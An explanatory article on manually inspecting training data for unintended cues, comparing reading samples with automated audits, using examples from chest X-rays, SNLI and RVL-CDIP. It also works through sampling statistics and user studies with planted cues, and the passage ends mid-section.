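# Manual inspection of training data as a safeguard against unintended learned cues

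## What manual inspection is and what it is meant to catch

In manual inspection of training data, people look at the raw examples and labels before a machine-learning model is trained on them. Inspection is needed because supervised training adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels, using any feature that helps. A feature that predicts the label in the training data, but that nobody meant the model to learn, is an unintended cue, or shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for the resulting decision rules, which do well on standard benchmarks but "fail to transfer to more challenging testing conditions". The main alternative to reading the data is an automated audit, which is a computation over the dataset, or over a model trained on it, that searches for defects or unintended cues.

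### An example with two hospitals

Suppose a team collects 2,000 chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector, half from each of two hospitals. The first hospital treats most of the region's pneumonia, and 400 of its 1,000 films show the disease. The second has 20 pneumonia films in its 1,000. Technicians at the first hospital also stamp a small marker in the corner of every film. Without using the lungs at all, a model could give every stamped film a high score and every unstamped film a low one. It would then score 400 of the 420 pneumonia films high (95%) and 980 of the 1,580 others low (62%).

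Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the two percentages above, so a rule based on the marker alone has an AUC of about 0.79. At a third hospital that stamps nothing, the same rule gives every patient the same score, and the AUC drops to 0.5. Testing on held-out films from the original two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the marker predicts the label there too.

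Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a real case very close to this one in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled test X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on the pooled test X-rays and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which were not used in its training.

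They then built training sets that differed only in the pneumonia rate at each of the two hospitals. When the rate was 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on pooled films and 0.732 on Indiana's. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana's figures are rough because it had only 39 pneumonia films. Even so, the gain appeared when only the mix of patients changed and did not carry over to Indiana, so better reading of lungs is unlikely to explain it.

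### The defects

The hospital in the example is a confound, a factor associated with both the input and the label. It determines whether a film has a marker, and it is correlated with the patient's chance of having pneumonia. Labelling can also introduce confounds. Zech and colleagues suspected that Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate was due partly to its many bedridden inpatients and partly to a looser labelling rule, which counted a film as positive when the radiologist reported pneumonia as a possibility.

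An annotation artifact is a pattern that annotators leave in the data through how they write or label examples. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found many in SNLI, a dataset for teaching models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradicting sentence saying that she is not taking money for them. Workers used negation so often in contradicting sentences that words like "no" and "nobody" indicate the label "contradiction" regardless of the caption. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar artifacts when language models write the sentences instead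 of crowd workers.

A label error is an example whose recorded label is wrong by the dataset's own definition, such as a clear chest X-ray labeled "pneumonia". Some datasets don't provide such definitions. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. The dataset's creators had never published criteria for these types, so the auditors had to write their own before they could identify errors. About 10.5% of the labels are wrong by those criteria, though the auditors concede that another team would distinguish letters from memos differently.

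Positive predictive value, a common measure of label quality, is the share of examples with a given label that have the property it names. If a radiologist rereads 50 films labelled "pneumonia" and finds the disease in 40, the value is 80%. It does not account for films that show pneumonia but were labelled healthy.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. In the X-ray example, it would occur if a patient had films taken on Monday and Tuesday and one went into the training set and the other into the test set. How close a copy has to be depends on the task. Larson and Leach count two different purchase orders on the same printed form as near-duplicates, because the task is to name the type of document and the form reveals it. By that definition, 35.2% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data. A person reading one page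 at a time can catch a label error, but detecting contamination requires comparing two items, perhaps a hundred thousand pages apart, which is impossible for someone who reads only the training set.

### Forms of manual inspection

Reading a random sample takes the least work. If the X-ray team draws 100 films at random and finds five wrong labels, it can estimate the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, with a margin of error. Free browsing is meant for discovering problems and doesn't provide such an estimate. An expert opens films in any order, sorts them by label or date, and follows up whatever looks odd. Andrej Karpathy's 2019 guide for practitioners, *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, puts this kind of browsing before any programming and recommends spending hours scanning through thousands of examples, because the brain is "pretty good at this".

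Relabelling is a more formal method in which a reader gives each example a new label, preferably without seeing the old one, and then compares the two. Full reviews are rare because they cover every example. Seven student volunteers took about two years to review the 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages from a single category, and the project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" answer. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, gives the example of an artist, Pipkin, who spent hundreds of hours watching an entire video dataset.

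Teams also mix these forms. For *XDomainBench* (2026), a set of scientific reasoning problems, six PhD students checked half of the items one by one, found 0.4% of them faulty, and used the patterns in those faults to screen the other half. In machine-ranked review, an algorithm ranks the examples by how suspicious they look, and people check the highest-ranked ones first. This saves a lot of reading, but people see mainly the kinds of examples the algorithm ranks as suspicious.

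### What an automated audit computes

A simple count would be enough for the stamped marker. Of the 2,000 films, 400 (20%) have the stamp and show pneumonia. If stamp and disease were unrelated, that share would be the product of their separate rates, 50% times 21%, or 10.5%. They therefore occur together 1.9 times as often as expected. Gururangan and colleagues used the logarithm of this ratio, the pointwise mutual information, to list the words most strongly associated with each label in SNLI.

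A count like this is possible only if someone has recorded which films carry a stamp. If no one has, an auditor can train a model to look for a signal. In a partial-input test, the auditor trains a classifier on inputs that should not reveal the label, such as the corners of the films with the lungs cropped out, and checks whether it beats guessing. Larson and Leach did this with the identification codes that the parties to the lawsuits had stamped on the pages. A classifier given only features of the codes predicted the correct document type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Auditors also train models to recognise the suspected confound itself, search for near-identical examples, or flag labels that conflict with a trained model's confident predictions.

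### How a cue can be seen

Much of the disagreement over manual inspection is easier to follow if we sort cues by what a person would have to do to notice them.

A person can recognise some cues in a single example. RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages with the phrase "image not available", and 375 of them are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every such page in the test set as an advertisement. Anyone who opens one of these pages can see that something has gone wrong. The hospital's marker is a little harder to recognise as a cue, because although it is plainly visible on one film, the person inspecting it has to become suspicious and look at more films to see that it goes with pneumonia.

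Other cues, such as sentence length, show only when someone compares many examples by label. In SNLI, the median "neutral" sentence has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed sentences have seven or fewer. A nine-word sentence doesn't look strange on its own. Gururangan and colleagues write that artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect"; the problem is how features are distributed across the labels. Individual words that signal a label can also be rare. The five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI each appear in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradictions, so a person who reads a hundred contradictions might see a given word three times or never.

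The stamped codes on the tobacco papers are another example, even though they are plainly visible on 92% of the pages sampled. On handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with the digit 5, but discovering this takes a tally. People can find such patterns by eye if they read enough and group what they read. People reviewing RVL-CDIP noticed that press releases were filed under both "news article" and "presentation", more often the latter, but only after they had gone through a large part of both categories.

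Other cues are imperceptible to human readers. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, something clinical experts cannot do. On X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the models identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Body mass index, one of the explanations they tested, predicted race barely better than chance.

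Camera settings and file compression leave imperceptible traces in a photograph's pixels, and *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports that these are easy to recover from the internal representations of image models. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues tested whether models use such traces in *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026). They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 22 combinations of settings, and varied how consistently they paired each kind of object with one combination. The more consistent the pairing, the better the network did on test photographs compressed by the same scheme. On the original test photographs, strong pairing lowered its accuracy and weak pairing made no noticeable difference. The natural link between compression and content in ImageNet is weak, so the experiment is better evidence that networks can exploit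 such traces than that the traces do much harm in ordinary use.

One dataset can contain all these kinds of cue at once. At the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study, technicians put a metal token in the corner of the field of view, where anybody can see it, and the network used it to tell where a film came from. But the network could also manage without the token. When the researchers divided NIH films into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. A team that spotted the token and painted it out would still have left the other cues in place.

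### Two positions

Some researchers consider looking at the data indispensable. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, calls it "a necessary component" of understanding such collections. One reason is that an audit tests the attributes and regularities somebody has thought of, whereas a person looking through the files may notice something nobody thought to test for. Paullada and colleagues credit meticulous manual audits with the most surprising and disturbing finds in large datasets, and see automated tools mainly as a guide to where to start looking.

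An audit tool that uses a trained model to flag labels will also miss errors that are frequent and consistent, because the model has learned them as the rule. Larson and Leach found this in RVL-CDIP. When an audit does detect a signal, someone still has to interpret it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), a study of synthetic training problems, describes a classifier that did worse than chance on the programming items. The researchers had to read individual items by hand to find the cause, which was that the method of making items differed from one subject to another.

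Critics of manual inspection accept that people have found important shortcuts by eye, but argue that automated methods would have found them sooner. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) make this claim for their own auditing method in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. Their case is stronger because nobody can read a billion captions, and some cues cannot be found by reading at all. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that reliance on a shortcut is a property of a population of images, so an audit should test for it at that level instead of depending on image-by-image inspection alone.

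Language models may be catching up with human reviewers even on faults that require reading comprehension. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to check test tasks against their reference solutions and compared the results with experts' revisions of 17 tasks. Only one issue escaped every model, although for some others the models identified the right area but not the specific fault. These were test tasks, not training data, and the models could compare an instruction with a solution, which is not possible with a set of X-rays.

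In the two-hospital example, the camps would disagree about whether reading the films or counting would find the marker first. A radiologist might ask about it within minutes, and a count would reveal it at once if the files recorded the hospital. The problem would be harder to catch if the films had no marker, the files did not record the hospital, and compression left a different trace at each site. Neither reading the films nor auditing the recorded attributes would reveal that difference. The team would probably learn of the problem only by testing the model on films from a third hospital.

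## What the size of a sample allows a reader to find

A reader can only find defects that appear in the sample. Suppose a share p of the examples in a large dataset has some defect, such as a wrong label. A random example lacks the defect with probability 1 − p, so n independently drawn examples all lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one defective example is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

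| Share of examples with the defect | Chance of meeting one in 100 examples | In 300 | In 1,000 | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 29,956 |

A reader who inspects 300 random examples, perhaps an afternoon's work, has a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a defect that affects 1% of the data. If the defect affects one example in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%, and the reader would need to inspect about 30,000 examples to reach 95%. RVL-CDIP has 494 "image not available" pages among its 400,000, so a reader of 300 random pages has a 31% chance of seeing at least one.

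### What a clean sample rules out

The formula also gives an upper limit on the defect rate when the reader finds no defects. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the defect rate at which a clean sample would occur 5% of the time. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the limit is roughly 3/n, or 1% for 300 clean examples. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. In a dataset of 550,000 examples, a 1% limit still allows up to 5,500 defective ones.

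The 95% is the chance that a sample of 300 would include a defect present in 1% of examples, not the chance that the data are fine. Veterinary epidemiologists have to make the same distinction when a country wants to declare its cattle free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...*, describe the task as "quantifying the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". They separate the chance that a survey detects an infection that is present from the chance that a herd is free of infection after a clean survey. The second chance also depends on how common the infection was before the survey. Suppose nine in ten crowdsourced datasets had a certain defect in 1% of their examples. After 300 clean examples, the chance that a given dataset has the defect would fall from 90% to about 31%. If only one in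 ten had it, the chance would fall from 10% to about 0.5%.

All of this assumes that examples are drawn independently. Readers often open a few files and read them from start to finish, and examples from one file may share an annotator, a scanner or a website. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives the standard correction. If the reader takes b examples from each group, and ρ measures how alike examples in a group are (0 for no more alike than any others, 1 for identical), the sample has to be larger by a factor of 1 + (b − 1)ρ. For brucellosis in cattle, with 20 animals from each herd and a ρ of 0.09, the factor is 2.71. With the same ρ, 300 examples taken 20 at a time from 15 annotators are equivalent to about 111 independent ones. In the worst case, 1% of annotators get every label wrong and the rest get none wrong. The 300 examples are then equivalent to only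 15, one for each annotator, and the chance of finding a wrong label drops from 95% to 14%. Drawing examples at random from the whole collection avoids this and takes little extra effort.

### When the reader overlooks a defect

A reader may also open a defective example and see nothing wrong. If s is the chance of recognising the defect, each draw leads to a discovery with probability ps, and the chance of at least one discovery in n draws is 1 − (1 − ps)^n. Meletis and colleagues give the same formula for imperfect diagnostic tests. For a defect in 1% of the data and an s of 0.5, reading 300 examples gives a 78% chance of discovery, and reading about 600 gives 95%. The limit after a clean sample rises to 3/(ns), or 2% for 300 examples. When s is zero, as with compression traces in an X-ray, the chance of discovery is zero however large the sample is.

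The value of s has to be measured by experiment, and it may not be constant. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes a laboratory search task in which detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing the target dropped from 50% to 1%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that expert mammographers missed far more cancers in routine screening than when the same cases made up half of a test session. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such effect, possibly because its task was easy. If the effect carries over to training data, rare defects are harder to find than the table suggests, because s falls along with p. The people in these studies also knew what they were looking for, but someone browsing a new dataset often does not.

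### A 5% acceptance rule

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to diagnose common thorax diseases on chest radiographs from radiology reports*, describe an inspection rule in enough detail to work out what it guarantees. They collected 10,002 chest X-rays from a provincial hospital in Vietnam and used a program to assign labels in five categories by searching the radiologists' reports for set phrases and keywords. A medical student specialising in radiology then inspected a random 5% of the data for unsuitable images and for labels that did not match the report, and a radiologist double-checked the work. Whenever they found an error, the team corrected it and drew another 5%, until they found no errors in a sample.

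A 5% sample of the 10,002 films contains about 500. If the first sample is clean and the readers overlook nothing, the rule of three puts the error rate below 0.6%, or about 60 films. This bound is useful for the whole collection but much weaker for rare categories. Only 222 films are labeled as showing an abnormal pleura, the membrane around the lungs, so a 5% sample contains about 11 of them. Even if all 11 are clean, the error rate in that category could be as high as 24%.

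Repeating the inspection until a sample comes back clean weakens the guarantee further. A collection with 60 faulty films has about a 5% chance of passing the first round, which is what the 95% limit means. If it fails, the team finds and corrects about three faults, then samples again from a collection that still has about 57. If each correction repairs only one film, the collection has roughly an even chance of passing within eight rounds, and it would then still contain 40 or more faulty films. With enough rounds it is certain to pass. The final clean sample looks the same whether it was the first or the eighth, so a team that uses such a rule should report the number of rounds, which Nguyen and colleagues do not do. The outcome is better if each error leads the team to a cause, such as a missing keyword, because one correction can then repair many labels.

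The labels in this collection were probably good anyway. In a separate evaluation, the team labelled 3,001 of the reports by hand and found that the program had made three mistakes. At that rate, the whole collection would have about ten mistakes, and a random sample of 500 reports would contain none about 60% of the time. The larger check is therefore much better evidence of quality than the 5% rule.

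Both checks compared labels with reports, one film at a time. If the hospital had used one machine mainly for its sickest patients, every film could have passed even though the collection had a confound.

### Cues that exist only as associations

Some associations are strong and common enough to show in a small sample. In the example with two hospitals, 300 random films would include about 63 with pneumonia, and about 60 of those would have the stamp, although only half of all films have it. A reader who kept a tally would notice this, but keeping one is not part of most readers' job, even in very large inspections.

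*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports a check of the labels in SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs described earlier. Four more people labeled each of about 57,000 pairs, for a total of some 228,000 readings. At least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of the pairs, and SNLI's creators concluded that the quality was high. The check was thorough for labels, but it could not reveal that certain words went with certain labels, because each reader judged one pair at a time and only the labels were compared. The paper prints "The man is sleeping" among a handful of randomly chosen examples, with five votes for contradiction. That label is correct, but later researchers found that "sleeping" is one of the words that help predict the contradiction label.

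In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) worked out how much data it takes to establish such an association. They start from the strong assumption that in a task requiring language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each should apply to half of the examples that contain a given word, and with three, to a third. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive film review, since the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems.

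Gardner and colleagues use a simple model of how people bias such data. A worker thinks of an example from an unbiased source. If it combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, the worker discards it with probability r and thinks of another. If the examples containing the word are initially split evenly between the two labels, the worker keeps all those with the favoured label and a share 1 − r of the others, so the favoured label ends up with a share of 1/(2 − r). This share is 0.5 when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 1 when r is 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles what biased writing produces, not that people really think this way.

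Collecting more data by the same process does not reduce the bias, because 1/(2 − r) does not depend on the number of examples. A larger dataset only brings the observed share closer to the biased value. Adding annotators helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but not if the habits have a common source. The roughly 2,500 people who wrote sentences for SNLI all worked from the same instructions.

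To decide whether a word's observed share is too far from the expected one to be chance, Gardner and colleagues use a z-test. If the word occurs n times, its observed share is q and the expected share is p0, then

z = (q − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

The numerator of z is the size of the skew, and the denominator is how much the share would typically vary by chance. Among the 28,000 words tested in SNLI, some would look skewed by chance alone, so the significance level of 0.01 is divided by 28,000 (the Bonferroni correction), and z has to exceed about 4.96.

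### A word that a reader would meet three times

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of the examples in a three-label dataset, and one label accounts for 40% of those examples instead of a third. In a three-label version of the model above, this happens if workers discard one in four of the examples that pair the word with either of the other two labels. The word has to occur about 1,230 times before an observed share of 40% passes the corrected test, which takes about 123,000 examples. Even then, a word whose true share is 40% would pass only about half the time, because the observed share varies from sample to sample.

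A person who reads 300 examples will see the word about three times. On average, 1.2 of those three would have the favoured label, compared with 1.0 if there were no skew. Even a careful expert could not draw a conclusion from so small a difference. Testing 28,000 words at once raises the number of occurrences needed, but a reader who suspected this one word in advance, and accepted the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would still need about 135 occurrences, or 13,500 examples. A program that counts words in all 550,000 training pairs of SNLI would find about 5,500 occurrences and a z of 10.5.

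A reader can find extreme cues in a far smaller sample. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) found that 2,368 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs containing "nobody" are contradictions. Fourteen "nobody" pairs would be enough to pass the corrected test if all were contradictions, and a reader would find that many in about 3,200 training pairs. Someone who read 300 pairs would probably see "nobody" once or twice, and might become suspicious after noticing that other negations also tend to appear in contradictions.

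### What the test found in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words above the threshold, many more than earlier work had suggested. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked words by pointwise mutual information. In a dataset with balanced labels, this measure depends only on the share of a word's examples that carry a given label, so it ranks words like "nobody" highly. The z-test also accounts for frequency, so it picks out ordinary words with a slight skew. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest scores for "neutral", while "there" ranks first and "near" fifth for "entailment".

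The instructions may explain some of this. Every worker saw the same three sample answers for a caption about two dogs running through a field. The sample for a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and the one for a sentence that might be true described puppies running "to catch a stick". Neither Bowman and colleagues nor Gardner and colleagues tested this connection, but it suggests that reading the annotators' instructions can be an easier way to find possible unintended cues than reading the sentences they wrote.

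A larger dataset will have more words above the threshold even if its words are no more skewed, because z grows with the square root of n. Gardner and colleagues found many fewer such words in a random 24% of SNLI, but the sample was no less biased. The number of flagged words is therefore a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

A statistically certain skew might also be too small to affect a model. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving single-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points for entailment. Gardner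 and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural and may not reflect how a model treats the same words in a sentence. The groups of 50 also mix strongly skewed words with mildly skewed ones, so the averages do not measure the effect of "for" alone.

Serrano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Competency Problems*, tested models on whole sentence pairs. They took the words most strongly tied to each label and compared a model's accuracy on test pairs where such a word appeared with its usual label and on pairs where it appeared with another. Models trained on SNLI were more accurate when the word had its usual label, by a margin that chance would produce less than once in 10^22 trials. This answers the complaint about unnatural inputs, but only for content words. The researchers left out very common function words, reasoning that frequency alone gives these high z-scores,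 so the case that "for" and "to" mislead models still depends on the one-word experiment.

They also tried to repair the data for 3,866 words at once by giving more weight to examples with unusual pairings. The average skew of single words in SNLI fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but the average skew of 200 randomly chosen two-word phrases rose from 0.059 to 0.122. The trained models remained clearly biased, so a complete list of skewed words is evidently not enough to fix a dataset.

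### Are all such correlations faults?

Many researchers reject the assumption that no single word should predict a label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses the example "the pizza was amazing". In a set of reviews by people who like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The z-test does not distinguish between the two words, although only "pizza" is likely to mislead a model on reviews by other people.

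Eisenstein then uses a toy grammar to work out when every word would be uninformative. Each sentence combines a subject, a verb phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Subjects would have to be unrelated to sentiment, and negated sentences would have to be as common as plain ones in both positive and negative reviews. People would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is delicious". Real language almost never meets these conditions, so words will correlate with labels even when no annotator is biased. In Eisenstein's view, a skewed word is a necessary but not sufficient sign of a spurious correlation, and identifying the harmful ones takes knowledge of the subject.

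Joshi, Pan and He (2022) similarly argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a model has to use negation words. If a premise says that a sum will grow, "it will not grow" contradicts it only because of the "not". The model goes wrong only if it relies on "not" and ignores the rest of the sentence. By contrast, a model can ignore a director's name in a film review and lose nothing.

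*Competency Problems* anticipates part of this. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, and object to it only when the aim is to build or test a machine that understands language. Serrano and colleagues later applied the assumption only to two tasks where they considered it relatively uncontroversial, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions are duplicates. The assumption is hard to fault as a way to find suspect cues in those tasks, but it is much less convincing as a definition of a defect, particularly for tasks like sentiment analysis.

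In practice, somebody has to read the flagged items. Gardner and colleagues did so when they applied the test to a grammar task, deciding whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" scored far above the threshold, but they dismissed it as a fact about English, where "of" hardly ever attaches to "have". A person can judge a list of flagged combinations in minutes, but would have to read tens of thousands of sentences to find them without the test.

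The test can also miss cues, because it covers only the features on its list. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example dataset of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so it would pass any single-word test. A model could still memorise the four pairs without learning what "not" does, and would then get "not very good" wrong. Auditors could also test pairs, but 28,000 words make 784 million ordered pairs. Correcting for that many tests raises the number of occurrences needed in the earlier example from 1,230 to about 2,200, and most pairs are far rarer than single words. Auditors can avoid listing combinations by running a partial-input test on one of the two sentences.

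## Experiments on whether people notice a planted cue

Researchers cannot easily measure how often people recognise an unintended cue in real data, because nobody has a complete list of the cues it contains. Some researchers therefore plant a cue by building a dataset in which an irrelevant feature correlates with the label. They show people images from the dataset and count how many people identify the feature. Most of these experiments come from research on explanation methods, which are tools meant to reveal what a trained model relies on. The researchers needed a baseline for their tools, so they measured how well people do by looking at the images alone. These baselines are among the few measurements of human inspection.

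### Two invented animals

*Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) describes a program that draws two kinds of imaginary animal. Each animal has eight blocks, with four in a row forming the spine and two at each end forming the arms. A Stretchy has both pairs of arms moved outwards, and a Peaky has one pair moved inwards. People can learn the difference in minutes, and they have no prior ideas about what a classifier should look at, unlike some participants in an earlier study with photographs, who started reasoning about horse-riding equipment.

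The program also sets each animal's colour, block shape, angle and bend, and the colour of the background. To plant a cue, a researcher samples one of these properties from a different range for each kind of animal. In the published example code, every Peaky turns by up to 45 degrees one way and every Stretchy by up to 45 degrees the other way. Such a cue would add little if the arms identified every animal, so the researchers let the two kinds' arm positions overlap slightly. Some animals then can't be identified by their arms alone, and colour or rotation helps to classify them.

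Schuessler and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which they had planted a colour cue and a rotation cue. Thirty people with academic degrees, recruited online, studied a grid of 150 images in 30 rows and five columns. Each column covered a range of classifier scores, from confident "Stretchy" on the left to confident "Peaky" on the right. Participants then rated how plausible it was that the classifier used various features. Twenty-five (83%) identified arm position, the intended feature, while 14 (47%) identified rotation and 13 (43%) identified colour. Most correctly rejected the animal's posture (90%) and the background (83%), so they were not simply agreeing with every feature. With so few participants, the figures for the two planted cues are uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

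The researchers wanted cues that a classifier would use but people would find hard to see, so a detection rate of about half was a success for them. That rate does not mean that people miss half of all shortcuts. More people would presumably have noticed a stronger colour difference. The paper does not report how strong the two cues were, so readers cannot use the results to predict how many people would notice a cue of a given strength.

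The participants also had help that a reader of raw training data lacks. Sorting the images by score puts animals that the classifier treats alike next to each other, but this can't be done before the classifier is trained. The statements also named the features, and judging whether colour matters is probably much easier than thinking of colour unprompted. The images were also far simpler than a chest X-ray, with one object on a plain background and about ten properties that could vary. On the other hand, most participants in such studies are lay people who spend about an hour on the task, and a specialist with a week might do better.

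### A colour cue and a shape cue

The same group ran a larger version a year later. *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) specifies exactly how the cues were constructed. The position of the limbs, now called legs, is a number from 0 (inwards) to 1 (outwards). Peekies (the paper's spelling) have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies from 0.48, so an animal between 0.48 and 0.52 is equally likely to be either.

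The researchers planted one cue in the block shape and another in the colour. Clear Peekies have mostly cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly round ones, but shape is random in the ambiguous band between 0.45 and 0.55, so it only repeats what the legs already show. Colour helps within that band, where Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue. This tendency fades as the legs become clearer.

To measure how much the classifier relied on each property, the researchers changed one at a time and counted how often the classifier's decision reversed. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of decisions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The colour changes mostly pushed the score in a consistent direction, but the background changes did not.

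Participants watched three short videos, passed comprehension tests, and saw 50 images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. They then marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier, earning a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The first study used only this grid, with 50 people. The second assigned 240 people to the grid or to one of two explanation methods. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers, 43 remained in the first study and 192 in the second.

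| Attribute (correct answer) | Plain grid, first study (43 people) | Plain grid, second study (71) | Counterfactual images (62) | Concept explanations (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 86% | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 49% | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 74% | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 86% | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Rotation or bending (irrelevant) | 72% | 70% | 71% | 32% |

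Of the 114 people who saw the plain grid in either study, 63 (55%) said that colour mattered. That is close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, but they were not guessing at random, because only nine said that the background mattered. Many more (98) identified block shape, although the classifier relied on it less than on colour. Shape is more conspicuous because it differs plainly between typical Peekies and typical Stretchies, while colour separates only the doubtful animals.

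Judging by their written answers, many participants missed the colour because they expected every image to fit the rule. One person had noticed blue animals of both kinds and wrote, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most of those who reasoned this way failed to find the colour cue, while people who thought in terms of "more likely" coped better with the exceptions. This mistake would be serious with real data, where few cues are perfect. In the example with two hospitals, 600 of the 1,000 stamped films show no pneumonia, so a reader who expected every film to fit would dismiss the stamp.

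### Whether explanation methods help

A counterfactual image shows how an input would have to change to alter the classifier's score. Sixt and colleagues made theirs with a network that can run in reverse. It turns an image into a list of numbers and computes a score from them. The researchers shifted the numbers in the direction that raises or lowers the score, then ran the network backwards to get an altered image. In a row of these images, a Peeky gradually becomes a Stretchy, and its colour and blocks change along with its legs.

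With these images, 82% of people identified the colour cue, compared with 59% of those who saw the plain grid in the same study. But the background also changed very slightly along each row. Twelve people took this as a sign that the background mattered, and accuracy on it fell from 96% to 79%. Overall accuracy was 84.5% with counterfactuals and 80.8% with the plain grid, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had not planned to compare single attributes, so the improvement on colour needs to be confirmed.

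Concept explanations did much worse, with an overall accuracy of 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In this method, an algorithm looks for recurring patterns in the network's internal activity, and the user sees example images with the matching regions highlighted. Users can't tell from a highlighted animal whether its colour, shape or angle matters, because all three occupy the same part of the image. A sorted grid of ordinary images was therefore a surprisingly strong baseline, even though almost half of its users did not notice the colour cue.

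### Telling people what to look for

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted cues in photographs of dogs by giving each of ten breeds its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, snow for Great Pyrenees and bamboo for Yorkshire terriers. They recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company selling dog classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and heat maps of the pixels that affected the predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the classifier was ready to sell.

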